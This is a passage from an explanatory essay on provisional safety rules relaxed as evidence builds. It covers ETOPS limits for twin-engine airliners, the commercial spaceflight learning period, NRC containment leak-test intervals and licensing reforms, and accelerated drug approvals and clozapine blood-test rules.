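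The table is an illustration, not the agency's own calculation, and it compares the worst engines allowed at each limit. For an engine that already meets the 0.02 rate, going from 120 to 180 minutes raises the risk by half. The formula also overstates the risk because it assumes the aircraft is always at the farthest permitted point from an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes the agency's own model, which multiplies the square of the shutdown rate by the length of the route and the average distance to an airport.

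Testing the 180-minute figure directly would be infeasible. Confirming it by the rule of three would take 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure, 10,000 times the 125,000 flight hours in which a twin accumulates 250,000 engine-hours.

Squaring the rate also magnifies any error in it. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has an observed rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate is about 0.042. At that rate, the risk of a double failure would be more than four times the figure in the table. Because the first 250,000 hours leave so much uncertainty, the shutdowns counted after approval are an important part of the evidence.

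The requirements also helped improve the engines. Before 1985, the FAA thought the industry could achieve a shutdown rate of 0.02 at best, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The agency credits design changes and aggressive maintenance by manufacturers and airlines trying to keep their fleets within the limits. Shutdowns were also expensive for airlines, whose representatives at a 1991 seminar put the average cost at $850,000, more than a typical airliner's annual profit. DeSantis reports that United Airlines applied the same maintenance practices to its four-engine 747s, which were exempt from the requirements, and had far fewer shutdowns as a result.

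### When one cause stops both engines

The formula assumes that the engines fail independently, as did the calculation that made the loss of Fukushima's generators look almost impossible. Pierre Sprey, a statistical expert, examined this assumption for Defense Daily when an advisory group proposed allowing twin-engine aircraft to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Assuming independent failures, he calculated a risk of 1.9 in 100 million on an eight-hour flight, which matches the table's 180-minute figure. He then supposed that one in every thousand shutdowns had a cause that would also stop the other engine.

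On that assumption, the added risk is 2*r*/1,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about 17 times the risk from independent failures. (The article gives the ratio as 1,668, apparently because of a factor-of-100 arithmetic error.) Halving the shutdown rate would only halve this risk. Shortening the permitted distance might not reduce it at all, because an aircraft that loses both engines at once can only glide and could not reach an airport even an hour away.

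Such failures have happened. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel because of a unit conversion error, and its captain glided it to a former air force base. In 2001, the crew of an Air Transat A330 did not realise that fuel was leaking, lost both engines over the Atlantic and glided to a landing in the Azores. The FAA said the two aircraft had been extremely lucky. Its 2007 rule requires a warning while there is still enough fuel to divert safely. It also limits maintenance on both engines during the same visit, which makes it less likely that one mechanic's mistake will disable both.

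Boeing's Richard Taylor had answered part of this objection in 1983. An aircraft without fuel loses all its engines, however many it has, so a third or fourth engine protects only against independent failures. Shared causes are therefore a poor reason to hold twins to a stricter limit than other aircraft. But Taylor's argument doesn't show that the total risk of losing both engines is close to the figures in the table.

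The safety record cannot settle the question either. Airlines had made more than 5.5 million extended flights with twins by the time of the 2007 rule, according to Boeing's *Significant Changes* (2015). If those flights averaged seven hours, Sprey's assumption implies one or two double failures from shared causes. DeSantis concludes that no extended flight has been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address, but that conclusion depends on how one classifies accidents. In 2008, ice in the fuel system of a British Airways 777 restricted the flow to both engines, and the aircraft crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow, killing no one. DeSantis excludes this crash because it happened during landing, although the ice had built up over a long flight.

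Defense Daily also questioned the shutdown counts, because a crew worried about an engine can leave it idling instead of switching it off, and the event is then not counted. It suggested tracking a second rate that includes idled engines. The FAA's definition of a shutdown still excludes an engine that loses thrust but keeps running, although manufacturers have to list such cases when they apply for approval based on service experience. A precursor such as engine shutdowns may become less informative once an airline's most profitable routes depend on a low count.

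Engine failure is also not the only reason an aircraft might need a nearby airport. In 1987, Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewers commissioned by the FAA criticized the agency for calculating diversion times without wind. A headwind could lengthen a diversion by at least 20 percent, but cargo fire suppression lasted only a few minutes beyond the nominal limit. The reviewers also thought it odd that the first single-engine flight to a diversion airport might carry passengers. The FAA resisted releasing their review for a year.

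The FAA later estimated that cargo fires occur about once in 10 million flight hours, around forty times as often as the independent double engine failures calculated for a three-hour diversion. For longer diversions, it therefore requires an engine shutdown rate of 0.01 regardless of the diversion time, and limits how far an aircraft may fly from an airport based on its most time-limited system, often fire suppression. European authorities wanted the required rate to fall gradually from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. Even for a ten-hour diversion, a rate of 0.01 implies fewer independent double failures than the 1988 rule allowed for a three-hour one.

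### Approving the 777 before it had flown a passenger

In 1990, Boeing launched the 777, a large twin-engine aircraft to compete with the four-engine Airbus A340. An airline could fly an A340 across the Pacific on its first day in service, but would have had to operate the 777 for two years before qualifying to fly it up to 180 minutes from an airport. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from the start, an approach known as Early ETOPS. Airbus and many pilots objected. Gary Wagner of Air Canada asked whether people really wanted to take a new aircraft to its limits "when the paint is still wet".

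The FAA agreed in 1994 to accept other evidence in place of the service record. Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, and show that it had removed the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft. It had to run each type of engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and fly a test aircraft 1,000 times. The failures in these tests had to be no worse than those expected of aircraft already approved. Boeing also had to report and correct problems quickly, before and after approval. During testing, the 777 flew on one engine for a total of 24 hours in simulated diversions, the same total time as all the diversions in the 767's first five years of extended flights.

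Evidence from the Airbus A320 partly persuaded the FAA. One version had only two shutdowns in its first two years. After four months in service, its shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the limit for 180 minutes, because one shutdown was divided by very few hours. That high early rate made it seem that the version needed more than a year to become reliable. The FAA concluded that it had been reliable from the beginning, although two shutdowns are thin evidence for that too.

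Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities would initially allow only 120 minutes from an airport. They would allow 180 after 20,000 hours of service with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines, or 50,000 with General Electric's GE90, which was not derived from an existing engine. Even with no shutdowns, 20,000 engine-hours would exclude only shutdown rates above 0.15 per 1,000 hours. The delay gave hidden faults some time to appear, but it could not demonstrate a rate of 0.02.

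In May 1995, the FAA approved the first 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. To satisfy its pilots, United stayed within 120 minutes for the first few months. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), none of the three engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service. Their twelve-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric. General Electric's rate exceeded the limit for one month.

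The approval was less sound than these rates suggest. Engineers discovered serious design faults in all three types after approval, and some could have caused shutdowns if mechanics had not found them by chance during other work. Most of the early faults had left signs on the engines from the 3,000-flight test, but inspectors had classed these signs as minor deviations and nobody had investigated how they might develop. Repair work also led to a shutdown in August 1996, after someone left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during a fleet upgrade, and the same mistake contributed to another in October. The FAA and the manufacturers kept the rates low by correcting such problems as they appeared.

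In March 2003, the crew of a United 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific after a bearing failed. They flew for 177 minutes on the other engine before landing safely in Hawaii.

Boeing also wanted early approval for a new generation of its 737, using much of the same process but without the 1,000 test flights. The FAA asked for 15,000 engine-hours in service instead. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown came in May, after about 30,000 hours, while the agency was still considering the application. By the end of July there had been six, from three different causes, and the rate had reached 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.05 for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. Airlines were adding flying hours so quickly that new problems appeared before the manufacturers could correct the old ones. The FAA approved the aircraft about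 a year after it entered service, when it had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020.

The clean record at 15,000 hours was never strong evidence, because an engine with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours would have a 28 percent chance of a clean record over that time. The FAA concluded that a serious failure in testing can show that an aircraft is not ready, but the absence of failures does not show that it is. It also doubted that 1,000 test flights would have revealed faults that 30,000 hours in service had not. In 2003, it proposed replacing the 1,000 flights with fewer, longer ones under realistic conditions, and requiring engineers to take the ground-test engines apart and examine every abnormal part.

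The 2007 rule nevertheless includes a combined method with the same minimum of 15,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer must also meet nearly all the Early ETOPS requirements, including the reporting system, but can skip the large programme of demonstration flights. Such a short record is mainly useful for revealing faults. Most of the evidence for reliability has to come from the design, the tests and experience with earlier aircraft, and that experience is useful only if the new engine resembles the old ones in the ways that affect reliability. DeSantis argued that regulators should apply similar principles to other new technology, such as the lithium-ion batteries of the 787.

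### The learning period in commercial spaceflight

The United States has taken almost the opposite approach to passengers on commercial spacecraft. In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect the people on board. The agency still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. It can also restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. Beyond that, companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and get their consent.

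Supporters call this a learning period. They argue that companies have flown too few people, in vehicles too different from one another, for anyone to know which rules would help, and that early rules might lock in poor designs. They are right that data are scarce. Even 100 flights without a passenger death would exclude only death rates above about one flight in 34, whereas airline twins could accumulate hundreds of thousands of engine-hours within a few years. Passengers who have read about the risks and accepted them are also in a different position from people who buy an ordinary airline ticket.

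But Congress set an end date for the period without requiring a number of flights or a level of reliability. The original bar was due to expire in 2012. Congress extended it several times, including in 2015, a year after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight and killed one of its pilots. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 moved the date to January 1, 2028. Manufacturers of twin-engine airliners had to produce evidence before they could sell aircraft for longer routes, but a spaceflight company can already carry passengers who consent, so it gains nothing comparable by proving that its vehicle is safe.

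## Nuclear plants and the interval between containment tests

A leak in a reactor's containment building can go unnoticed for years because the building is needed only in an accident, so the operator has to test for leaks. When the NRC made these tests less frequent, it also slowed the collection of evidence about whether testing less often was a mistake.

The containment is the steel or concrete structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. More than a hundred pipes, cables and other fittings pass through its wall. A rule that took effect in March 1973 required operators to test the containment for leaks. At least once every two years, they had to run local tests on the seals around these fittings and on the valves that close the pipes. Three times in ten years, they had to fill the whole building with compressed air and measure how fast it escaped. A typical limit was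 0.1 percent of the air per day for a pressurized-water reactor and 1 percent for a boiling-water reactor. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J*, the test frequencies came from conservative engineering judgment.

Each whole-building test cost about $1.89 million, mostly because it kept the reactor shut down for three to five extra days. In 1984 the NRC began looking for rules that cost a lot and did little for safety, and both operators and its own staff named the rule requiring these tests.

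### From three tests in ten years to one in fifteen

Test histories showed that the whole-building test seldom found anything new. In a 1988 NRC study, local tests caught 99 percent of leaks, although the study did not assess how dangerous the remaining leaks were. Risk models also suggested that leaks mattered little. Since the Reactor Safety Study, analysts had found that most of the danger comes from accidents in which the containment breaks open or radioactive material bypasses it. A 1986 study concluded that the NRC could allow a containment to leak 10 percent of its air per day with minimal effect on safety. The predicted risk rose several-fold only at leak rates of two to four times the building's volume per day.

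If leaks appear at random and last until the next test, an average leak lasts for half the interval between tests. That is 20 months with three tests in ten years, five years with one test in ten years, and seven and a half years with one test in fifteen years. Moving from the first schedule to the last makes it 4.5 times as likely that the building has a hidden leak when an accident happens. But this applies only to the few leaks that local tests miss, and those contribute little to the total risk. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the industry funds, estimated that the new schedule would raise the total risk by less than 1 percent.

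In September 1995, the NRC introduced a voluntary alternative called Option B, which relaxed the testing requirements but left the permitted leakage unchanged. An operator whose containment had passed two whole-building tests in a row could wait ten years before the next. Operators could also test most seals as rarely as once every ten years and most valves as rarely as once every five. The industry had wanted ten years for valves too, but the NRC thought the data were too uncertain. After a failed whole-building test, the operator had to repair the leak, pass a repeat test, and pass another within 48 months to regain the ten-year interval.

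From 2001, many operators asked for a one-time extension of the test interval to fifteen years. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, then proposed fifteen years as a permanent option in a guideline that Butler (2007) sent to the NRC. To use it, a plant would need two successful tests, extra inspections and its own risk assessment. The NRC accepted the proposal in 2008. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (2023), the NRC's current guide, endorses intervals of fifteen years for tests of the whole building and 75 months for tests of valves.

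### What fewer tests do to the evidence

In its 2003 review of Option B, the NRC judged the change a success. Every operating plant had adopted at least part of it, and the agency estimated that going from three whole-building tests to one would cut their cost by about 67 percent. It also concluded from risk models and "very limited failure data" that plants had remained as safe as before, but acknowledged that operators would probably take longer to notice a deteriorating containment. Most plants had switched in 1996 or 1997, so hardly any of the new ten-year intervals had ended when the NRC finished the manuscript in November 2002.

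The review also relied on the number of valve failures reported each year, which showed no significant change in trend. This is weak evidence, because when operators lengthen the interval between tests, they find fewer failures at first even if valves leak as often as before. Faults that the old schedule would have caught stay undetected until the next test.

The evidence on workers' radiation doses was weaker still. The combined dose of workers at an average plant fell from 202 rem in 1995 to 122 rem in 2001, and the NRC wrote that this matched the reduction it had expected. But it had expected less testing to reduce doses by about 81 rem a year across the entire industry. With roughly a hundred reactors, that is about 0.8 rem per reactor, or 1 percent of the fall at an average plant.

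Better data were available by March 2013, when 94 reactors had received a one-time extension of the test interval to fifteen years and 75 had been tested at the end of it, with no reported failures. George Thomas of the NRC presented these figures to the agency's independent expert advisers, in a meeting transcribed as the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2013), and concluded that the extension had not affected performance. The results cannot establish that, because failures were already rare under the old schedule. But the 75 tests covered about 1,125 reactor-years, so by the rule of three, leaks large enough to fail the test appear less than once in 375 reactor-years. If each lasts seven and a half years, a containment has one at most 2 percent of the time. That may be enough, because the NRC's objective is that the containment should fail in no more than a tenth of core-damage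 accidents.

That calculation assumes the tests show the building's normal condition. Michael Corradini, a committee member, pointed out that operators do a lot of checking and tightening before a test. His colleague Charles Brown was puzzled that plants seemed to have fewer failures when they tested every fifteen years than every ten. Thomas credited better maintenance of the seals and valves, and another member, William Shack, added that operators had "learned how to take the test". The NRC staff also reported that valves on extended intervals failed about a tenth as often as valves had before 1995. Some of that difference may be due to selection, since a valve qualified for a longer interval only by passing two tests in a row.

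The calculation also assumes that leaks do not become more common with age. Three NRC engineers objected in *Containment Reliability and Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Ashar, Imbro and Terao, 2003) that the data behind the 1995 change came from plants less than fifteen years old that were still testing three times a decade. By 2000, corrosion had been found in the containments of four ageing plants. Some corrosion starts on surfaces that nobody can inspect, such as steel embedded in concrete. A whole-building test might detect it, but visual inspections, which the NRC kept at three per decade and made more formal in 1996, cannot. The risk studies that supported the longer interval had left out such corrosion. The NRC later required operators who wanted a fifteen-year interval to address the areas that cannot be inspected, but Thomas said in 2013 that its staff had not audited whether they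 were doing so.

When tests are less frequent, the regulator learns of leaks later, although a lasting leak will still be there at the next test. If corrosion began to cause leaks across the industry, operators testing every fifteen years would find each one after seven and a half years on average, and other plants would develop the same fault in the meantime. Combining data from many components can reduce some of this delay. When the committee's vice chairman, John Stetkar, asked how anyone could see a trend in a valve tested about nine times in sixty years, the staff replied that operators test a different group of seals and valves at every refuelling and then recalculate the total leakage from all of them.

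### From prescribed pessimism to best estimates

The evidence for relaxing the NRC's rule on emergency cooling came mainly from experiments. If a large coolant pipe breaks, pumps must get water to the core before the fuel overheats. No commercial reactor has had such a break, so operators have to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. The 1974 rule prescribed pessimistic assumptions for this calculation, such as that radioactive decay would produce 20 percent more heat than a standard reference gave.

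The pessimistic assumptions made up for ignorance about how steam and water behave in a broken cooling system. Over the next decade, researchers studied this in large experiments, including deliberate loss-of-coolant tests on a small reactor in Idaho. In 1988, the NRC kept the temperature limit but began to let operators use realistic models instead of pessimistic ones, if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Its guidance accepts 95 percent as high enough.

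A common way to meet this requirement uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Analysts run the model 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If more than 5 percent of possible outcomes were above the limit, the chance of all 59 runs staying below it would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. So 59 acceptable runs give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of outcomes are acceptable. However, the runs vary only the uncertainties that analysts have put into the model, so they can't account for a process the model leaves out.

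A realistic calculation also lets the operator see how much margin the old assumptions had concealed. Some plants used that margin to run at higher power, which could bring them closer to the limit even though the limit had not changed. The NRC has continued to revise this area. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, it denied a 2022 petition to change the analysis of coolant loss, because it was already working on a risk-informed approach to emergency cooling.

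### How much risk a change may add

In 1998, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which limits how much risk a change to a plant's licence may add. The limits apply to the frequency of core damage and of large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

| Added core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | Added frequency of large early releases, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the change |
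|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Generally acceptable |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Acceptable if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Normally unacceptable |

The plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, and the operator must monitor the results. For whole-building leak tests, the relevant limit is the one on early releases, because testing a containment less often does not make the core more likely to melt.

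Nobody could check these limits against the accident record, because an increase of one in a million per reactor-year would cause only one extra core melt in 10,000 years across a hundred reactors. The NRC therefore has to rely on risk models, although it had earlier warned about very low core-damage figures. Estimating a change in risk is easier than estimating the total, because many errors affect the before and after figures equally. But a model will still underestimate the change if it omits something the change makes worse, as the leak-test models omitted hidden corrosion. The guide also warns that many small relaxations affecting similar equipment could together cause an unacceptable number of failures.

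### Tightening after accidents

Accidents have tightened requirements much faster than accumulating evidence has relaxed them. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year and ordered improvements to operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Ashar and colleagues trace the agency's detailed studies of severe accidents to Three Mile Island. Those studies later provided much of the justification for relaxing leak tests.

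In 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for cooling their reactors in a disaster that cut off all power, and to install reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. In 2015, the NRC proposed making these orders part of its general regulations. When it adopted the rule in 2019, its commissioners voted three to two to remove a requirement to protect the portable equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as new estimates indicated.

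A quick reaction to an accident is reasonable, because one core melt in a few hundred reactor-years is much stronger evidence about the risk than the same period without one. But without an accident, tightening requirements can be difficult. Unless a new requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC must usually show that it would make existing plants substantially safer and that the added safety would justify the cost.

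### Reactors without a record

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. Many companies applying for licences want to build small reactors or use coolants other than water, and have little operating experience to cite. A separate framework, Part 53, already allows for this lack of experience. When the NRC proposed it, it aimed for the same level of safety as at existing plants, with more freedom in how to demonstrate it. An applicant can combine analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience to do so.

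The older rules also let an applicant test a full prototype. During the test period, the NRC can provisionally restrict where the prototype is located and how it runs, or require extra safety features.

In a final rule in October 2026, the NRC added another licensing route, which lets an applicant cite a design's authorization and test data from the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its safety features work. The order had called for faster approval of designs those departments had already tested, and said that the NRC should not revisit risks they had addressed. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), the applicant must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

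Test reactors can show that a passive cooling system removes heat as predicted, which is valuable if the physics was in doubt, but they provide very little evidence about rare failures. If ten test reactors each ran for two years without core damage, their record would rule out only rates above about one core damage event per seven reactor-years, whereas the NRC's objective is one per 10,000 reactor-years.

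The NRC has been more cautious in some of its other rules about applying evidence from one plant to another. Under the leak-test guideline, the operator of a new reactor design cannot get the fifteen-year interval permanently until containments of that design have been built and tested and the operator has confirmed that the older data apply. A quality-assurance option that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would be open only to later copies of a plant, and only if their safety equipment matched the original's.

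### Loosening many rules at once

That option is one of 17 changes in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the agency expects to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. In Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Supporters argue that engineers wrote many of the old requirements for large water-cooled reactors when they knew much less, and that decades of operation have since shown which ones matter.

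This argument is strongest for existing plants. The NRC would let them renew their licences for up to 40 years at a time instead of 20, because its inspections show that operators find and fix ageing problems in time. But renewal is also when the agency looks closely at a plant's plans for managing ageing. In the 2013 discussion, Stetkar mentioned that renewal gave the advisers a snapshot of how operators were dealing with degraded containments. With 40-year renewals, these reviews could be twice as far apart, and an operator on the longest test interval would do only two or three whole-building leak tests between them.

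Another change would tie the strictness of safety analysis to uncertainty, so that requirements relax as evidence accumulates. Operators would have to analyse any event that could start an accident if the upper 95 percent bound on its frequency was at least one in a million per reactor-year, and use stricter methods if the bound was above one in 10,000. Suppose that the median estimate for some kind of flood is one in 10 million. If the upper bound is 30 times the median, the operator has to analyse the flood. If better data reduce that factor to five, it generally does not.

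*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, generally supports the overhaul but objects to a draft statement that any plant complying with the existing rules has enough layers of protection. Those rules reflect weaknesses that engineers found by operating water-cooled reactors. For advanced designs with limited operating experience, the committee wrote that checking the same accidents "may not be obviously sufficient" and suggested a separate assessment. In November 2026, the NRC announced that it would limit the committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant issues, a change the committee's chairman supported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee would still review new kinds of reactor, but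 a slowly developing problem in familiar equipment might not look novel.

The proposal would also let operators make more changes without asking the NRC first. Each change could raise the core-damage frequency by at most one in 2 million per reactor-year, as long as the plant's total stayed below one in 10,000. A plant that started at one in 50,000 could in theory make about 160 such changes before reaching that limit. But it would also have to preserve its safety margins and layers of protection, and that requirement would probably stop it much sooner.

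Critics worry most about the combined effect of the new rules. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether the NRC had assessed them together. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, warned of contradictions between the rules. McGuire, writing for the group, said guardrails must remain.

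The order could also make later mistakes harder to correct. It directed the NRC to set stringent thresholds for when it can demand design changes after construction has begun, which protects builders from expensive delays. But construction and early operation are when engineers are likely to discover faults in a new design. Kaptur and Murray asked the NRC what level of performance would cause it to restore a requirement it had dropped. The guideline already specified this for leak tests. An operator that fails one has to test again within four years.

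## Medicines approved or monitored provisionally

Drug regulators use provisional limits in two ways. Under early approval, a regulator lets a company sell a drug on less evidence than usual and requires it to prove the benefit afterwards. The drug stays on sale if that evidence never arrives. Under restricted use, the regulator approves a drug but attaches conditions on its use, such as regular blood tests, and lifts them as safety data accumulate. These conditions stay in place if the expected data never arrive.

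### Harms that approval trials miss

Even an ordinary approval can leave rare or delayed harms undetected. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could have liver failure. A six-month trial also can't detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

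A drug's harm can be harder to detect when it adds to a common illness than when it causes a rare one. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack each year without a drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent. A one-year trial would need about 7,700 patients on the drug and as many on a placebo to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A doctor who sees one of the extra heart attacks has little reason to suspect the drug. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial found it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

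*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) later received a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, were the subject of a public safety communication, or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so the FDA mostly learned how doctors should use these drugs, and seldom that it should have refused them.

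A newer study by Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent. This figure includes routine additions to label warnings, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 32 percent. Six of the drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. Of the 13 drugs whose makers the FDA had told to analyse safety in follow-up studies, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This may be because closer study finds more problems, or because the FDA asked for it when it already suspected a drug.

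### Approval before proof of benefit

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, after patients' groups pressed for faster access to drugs for serious diseases. A company can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate measure, which stands in for what patients care about. For cancer drugs, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so shrinkage is good evidence that a drug is having an effect, but it is much weaker evidence that patients will live longer. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) note in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* that most analyses have found a low correlation between surrogates and survival. The company must therefore run confirmatory trials. If they succeed, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if they fail, it can withdraw the approval.

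*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) traced 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so the same drug can have several. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of the 167 to regular approval (61 percent), companies or the agency had withdrawn 31 (19 percent), and 34 were still unresolved. Among the resolved approvals, the median pivotal trial had 130 patients, and two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group.

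Some withdrawals are to be expected if the FDA approves drugs whose benefit is in doubt. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 9 because confirmatory data never came, and 10 over concerns about safety, efficacy or both. Approvals based on trials that showed little benefit were more likely to end in withdrawal.

Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean a drug extends life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the 102 converted approvals, 34 of the confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Only 35 reported quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Other trials may have ended too early to measure survival, but critics have also complained that many confirmatory trials measure only another surrogate.

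Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. These figures understate how long the process takes because they leave out approvals that are still unresolved, some of them very old. Du and colleagues looked at the 161 cancer approvals up to August 2025 that relied on trials without a comparison group. The FDA had not resolved 67 of these, of which 18 were past their deadline. Withdrawals among the 161 took five years on average and ten at the longest.

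A quarter of the confirmatory trials had not begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Drugs whose trials were already running took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for drugs whose trials were not. When approval was withdrawn instead, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the trial was already running and 7.3 years if it was not. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it, and a company that fears a bad result has less reason to finish the trial quickly. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

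### Europe's conditional and adaptive licences

The European Union has had a similar route since 2006. A conditional authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it each year until it has supplied the missing data. An American accelerated approval, by contrast, continues until someone ends it. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed its first ten years of conditional authorisations. Of 30, 11 had become standard authorisations, after about four years on average, and none had been revoked. In 2023, however, the agency recommended against renewing the authorisation of Blenrep, a drug for multiple myeloma, after a confirmatory trial failed to show that it delayed the disease's progression longer than an existing treatment.

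In *Adaptive Licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler, then the EMA's senior medical officer, and colleagues proposed going further. A regulator would first license a drug for a small group of patients who stood to gain the most, collect data on how they fared, and widen the licence in stages planned in advance. Eichler and his colleagues objected to treating approval as a single moment when an experimental drug becomes safe and effective. *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases* describes the scheme as a graded and tightly managed entry to the market. It resembles confidence bootstrapping for self-driving cars, but has no formula for the size of each step.

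From 2014 to 2016, the EMA ran a pilot called "adaptive pathways", a name that *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) also adopted. Companies submitted 62 drugs, and the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion. The pilot consisted of advice on development plans, so it could show that companies were interested but not whether patients would be better off.

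Courtney Davis and colleagues criticised the idea in the *BMJ* in 2016, arguing that companies often fail to complete the studies they promise and that regulators find it hard to remove a drug once patients are using it. Some confirmatory trials in the United States have been very late, which partly supports their argument. But most of the drugs in those trials went from no access to general sale in one step. A company with a narrow licence would have more reason to finish its studies, because it could not sell to other patients until it did. This incentive would work only if doctors kept to the licence, and in many countries they may legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses.

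### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, is the clearest case of a restriction that regulators relaxed in steps. It can destroy a patient's neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Doctors call this severe neutropenia or agranulocytosis, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. In Finland in the 1970s, 18 of about 2,000 patients developed it and eight died, according to *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*. (*Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* puts the deaths at nine.)

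The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 because it helped patients whom other drugs had failed. In the trial that supported approval, 30 percent of these patients responded to clozapine and 4 percent to another antipsychotic. Patients had to have a weekly blood test for as long as they took the drug, and pharmacies could not dispense it without one. The table tracks these rules using an FDA briefing document (2024) and a study of American veterans in its addendum.

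| Year | Rule on blood tests | Evidence on severe neutropenia |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Weekly throughout treatment | 15 cases in 1,743 patients, an estimated 1.3% within a year |
| 1998 | Every two weeks after six months | 96,821 patients: 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months, 0.7 from then to two years |
| 2005 | Every four weeks after a year | Same patients: 0.4 from two to three and a half years, 0.2 after that |
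| 2025 | Same schedule, but only recommended | 6,488 veterans: about 0.4% within a year |

The compulsory tests helped produce the evidence for relaxing them, because the manufacturer, Novartis, had to keep a register of everyone taking the drug. The register showed that the risk peaked in the third month, at 29 severe cases per 1,000 patient-years, or one for about every 1,800 weekly tests. After three and a half years, there was one severe case for every 260,000 weekly tests.

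These rates can't directly show what would happen without testing, because the patients were having regular tests and doctors stopped the drug when a patient's count began to fall. Novartis estimated that if all tests stopped after six months, the rate would be 3.6 per 1,000 patient-years, about five times the observed 0.7. It also argued that the FDA was being inconsistent, since it did not require blood tests for sulfasalazine, with a rate of 3, or ticlopidine, with a rate of at least 8. The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after the first year, but the agency only made them less frequent.

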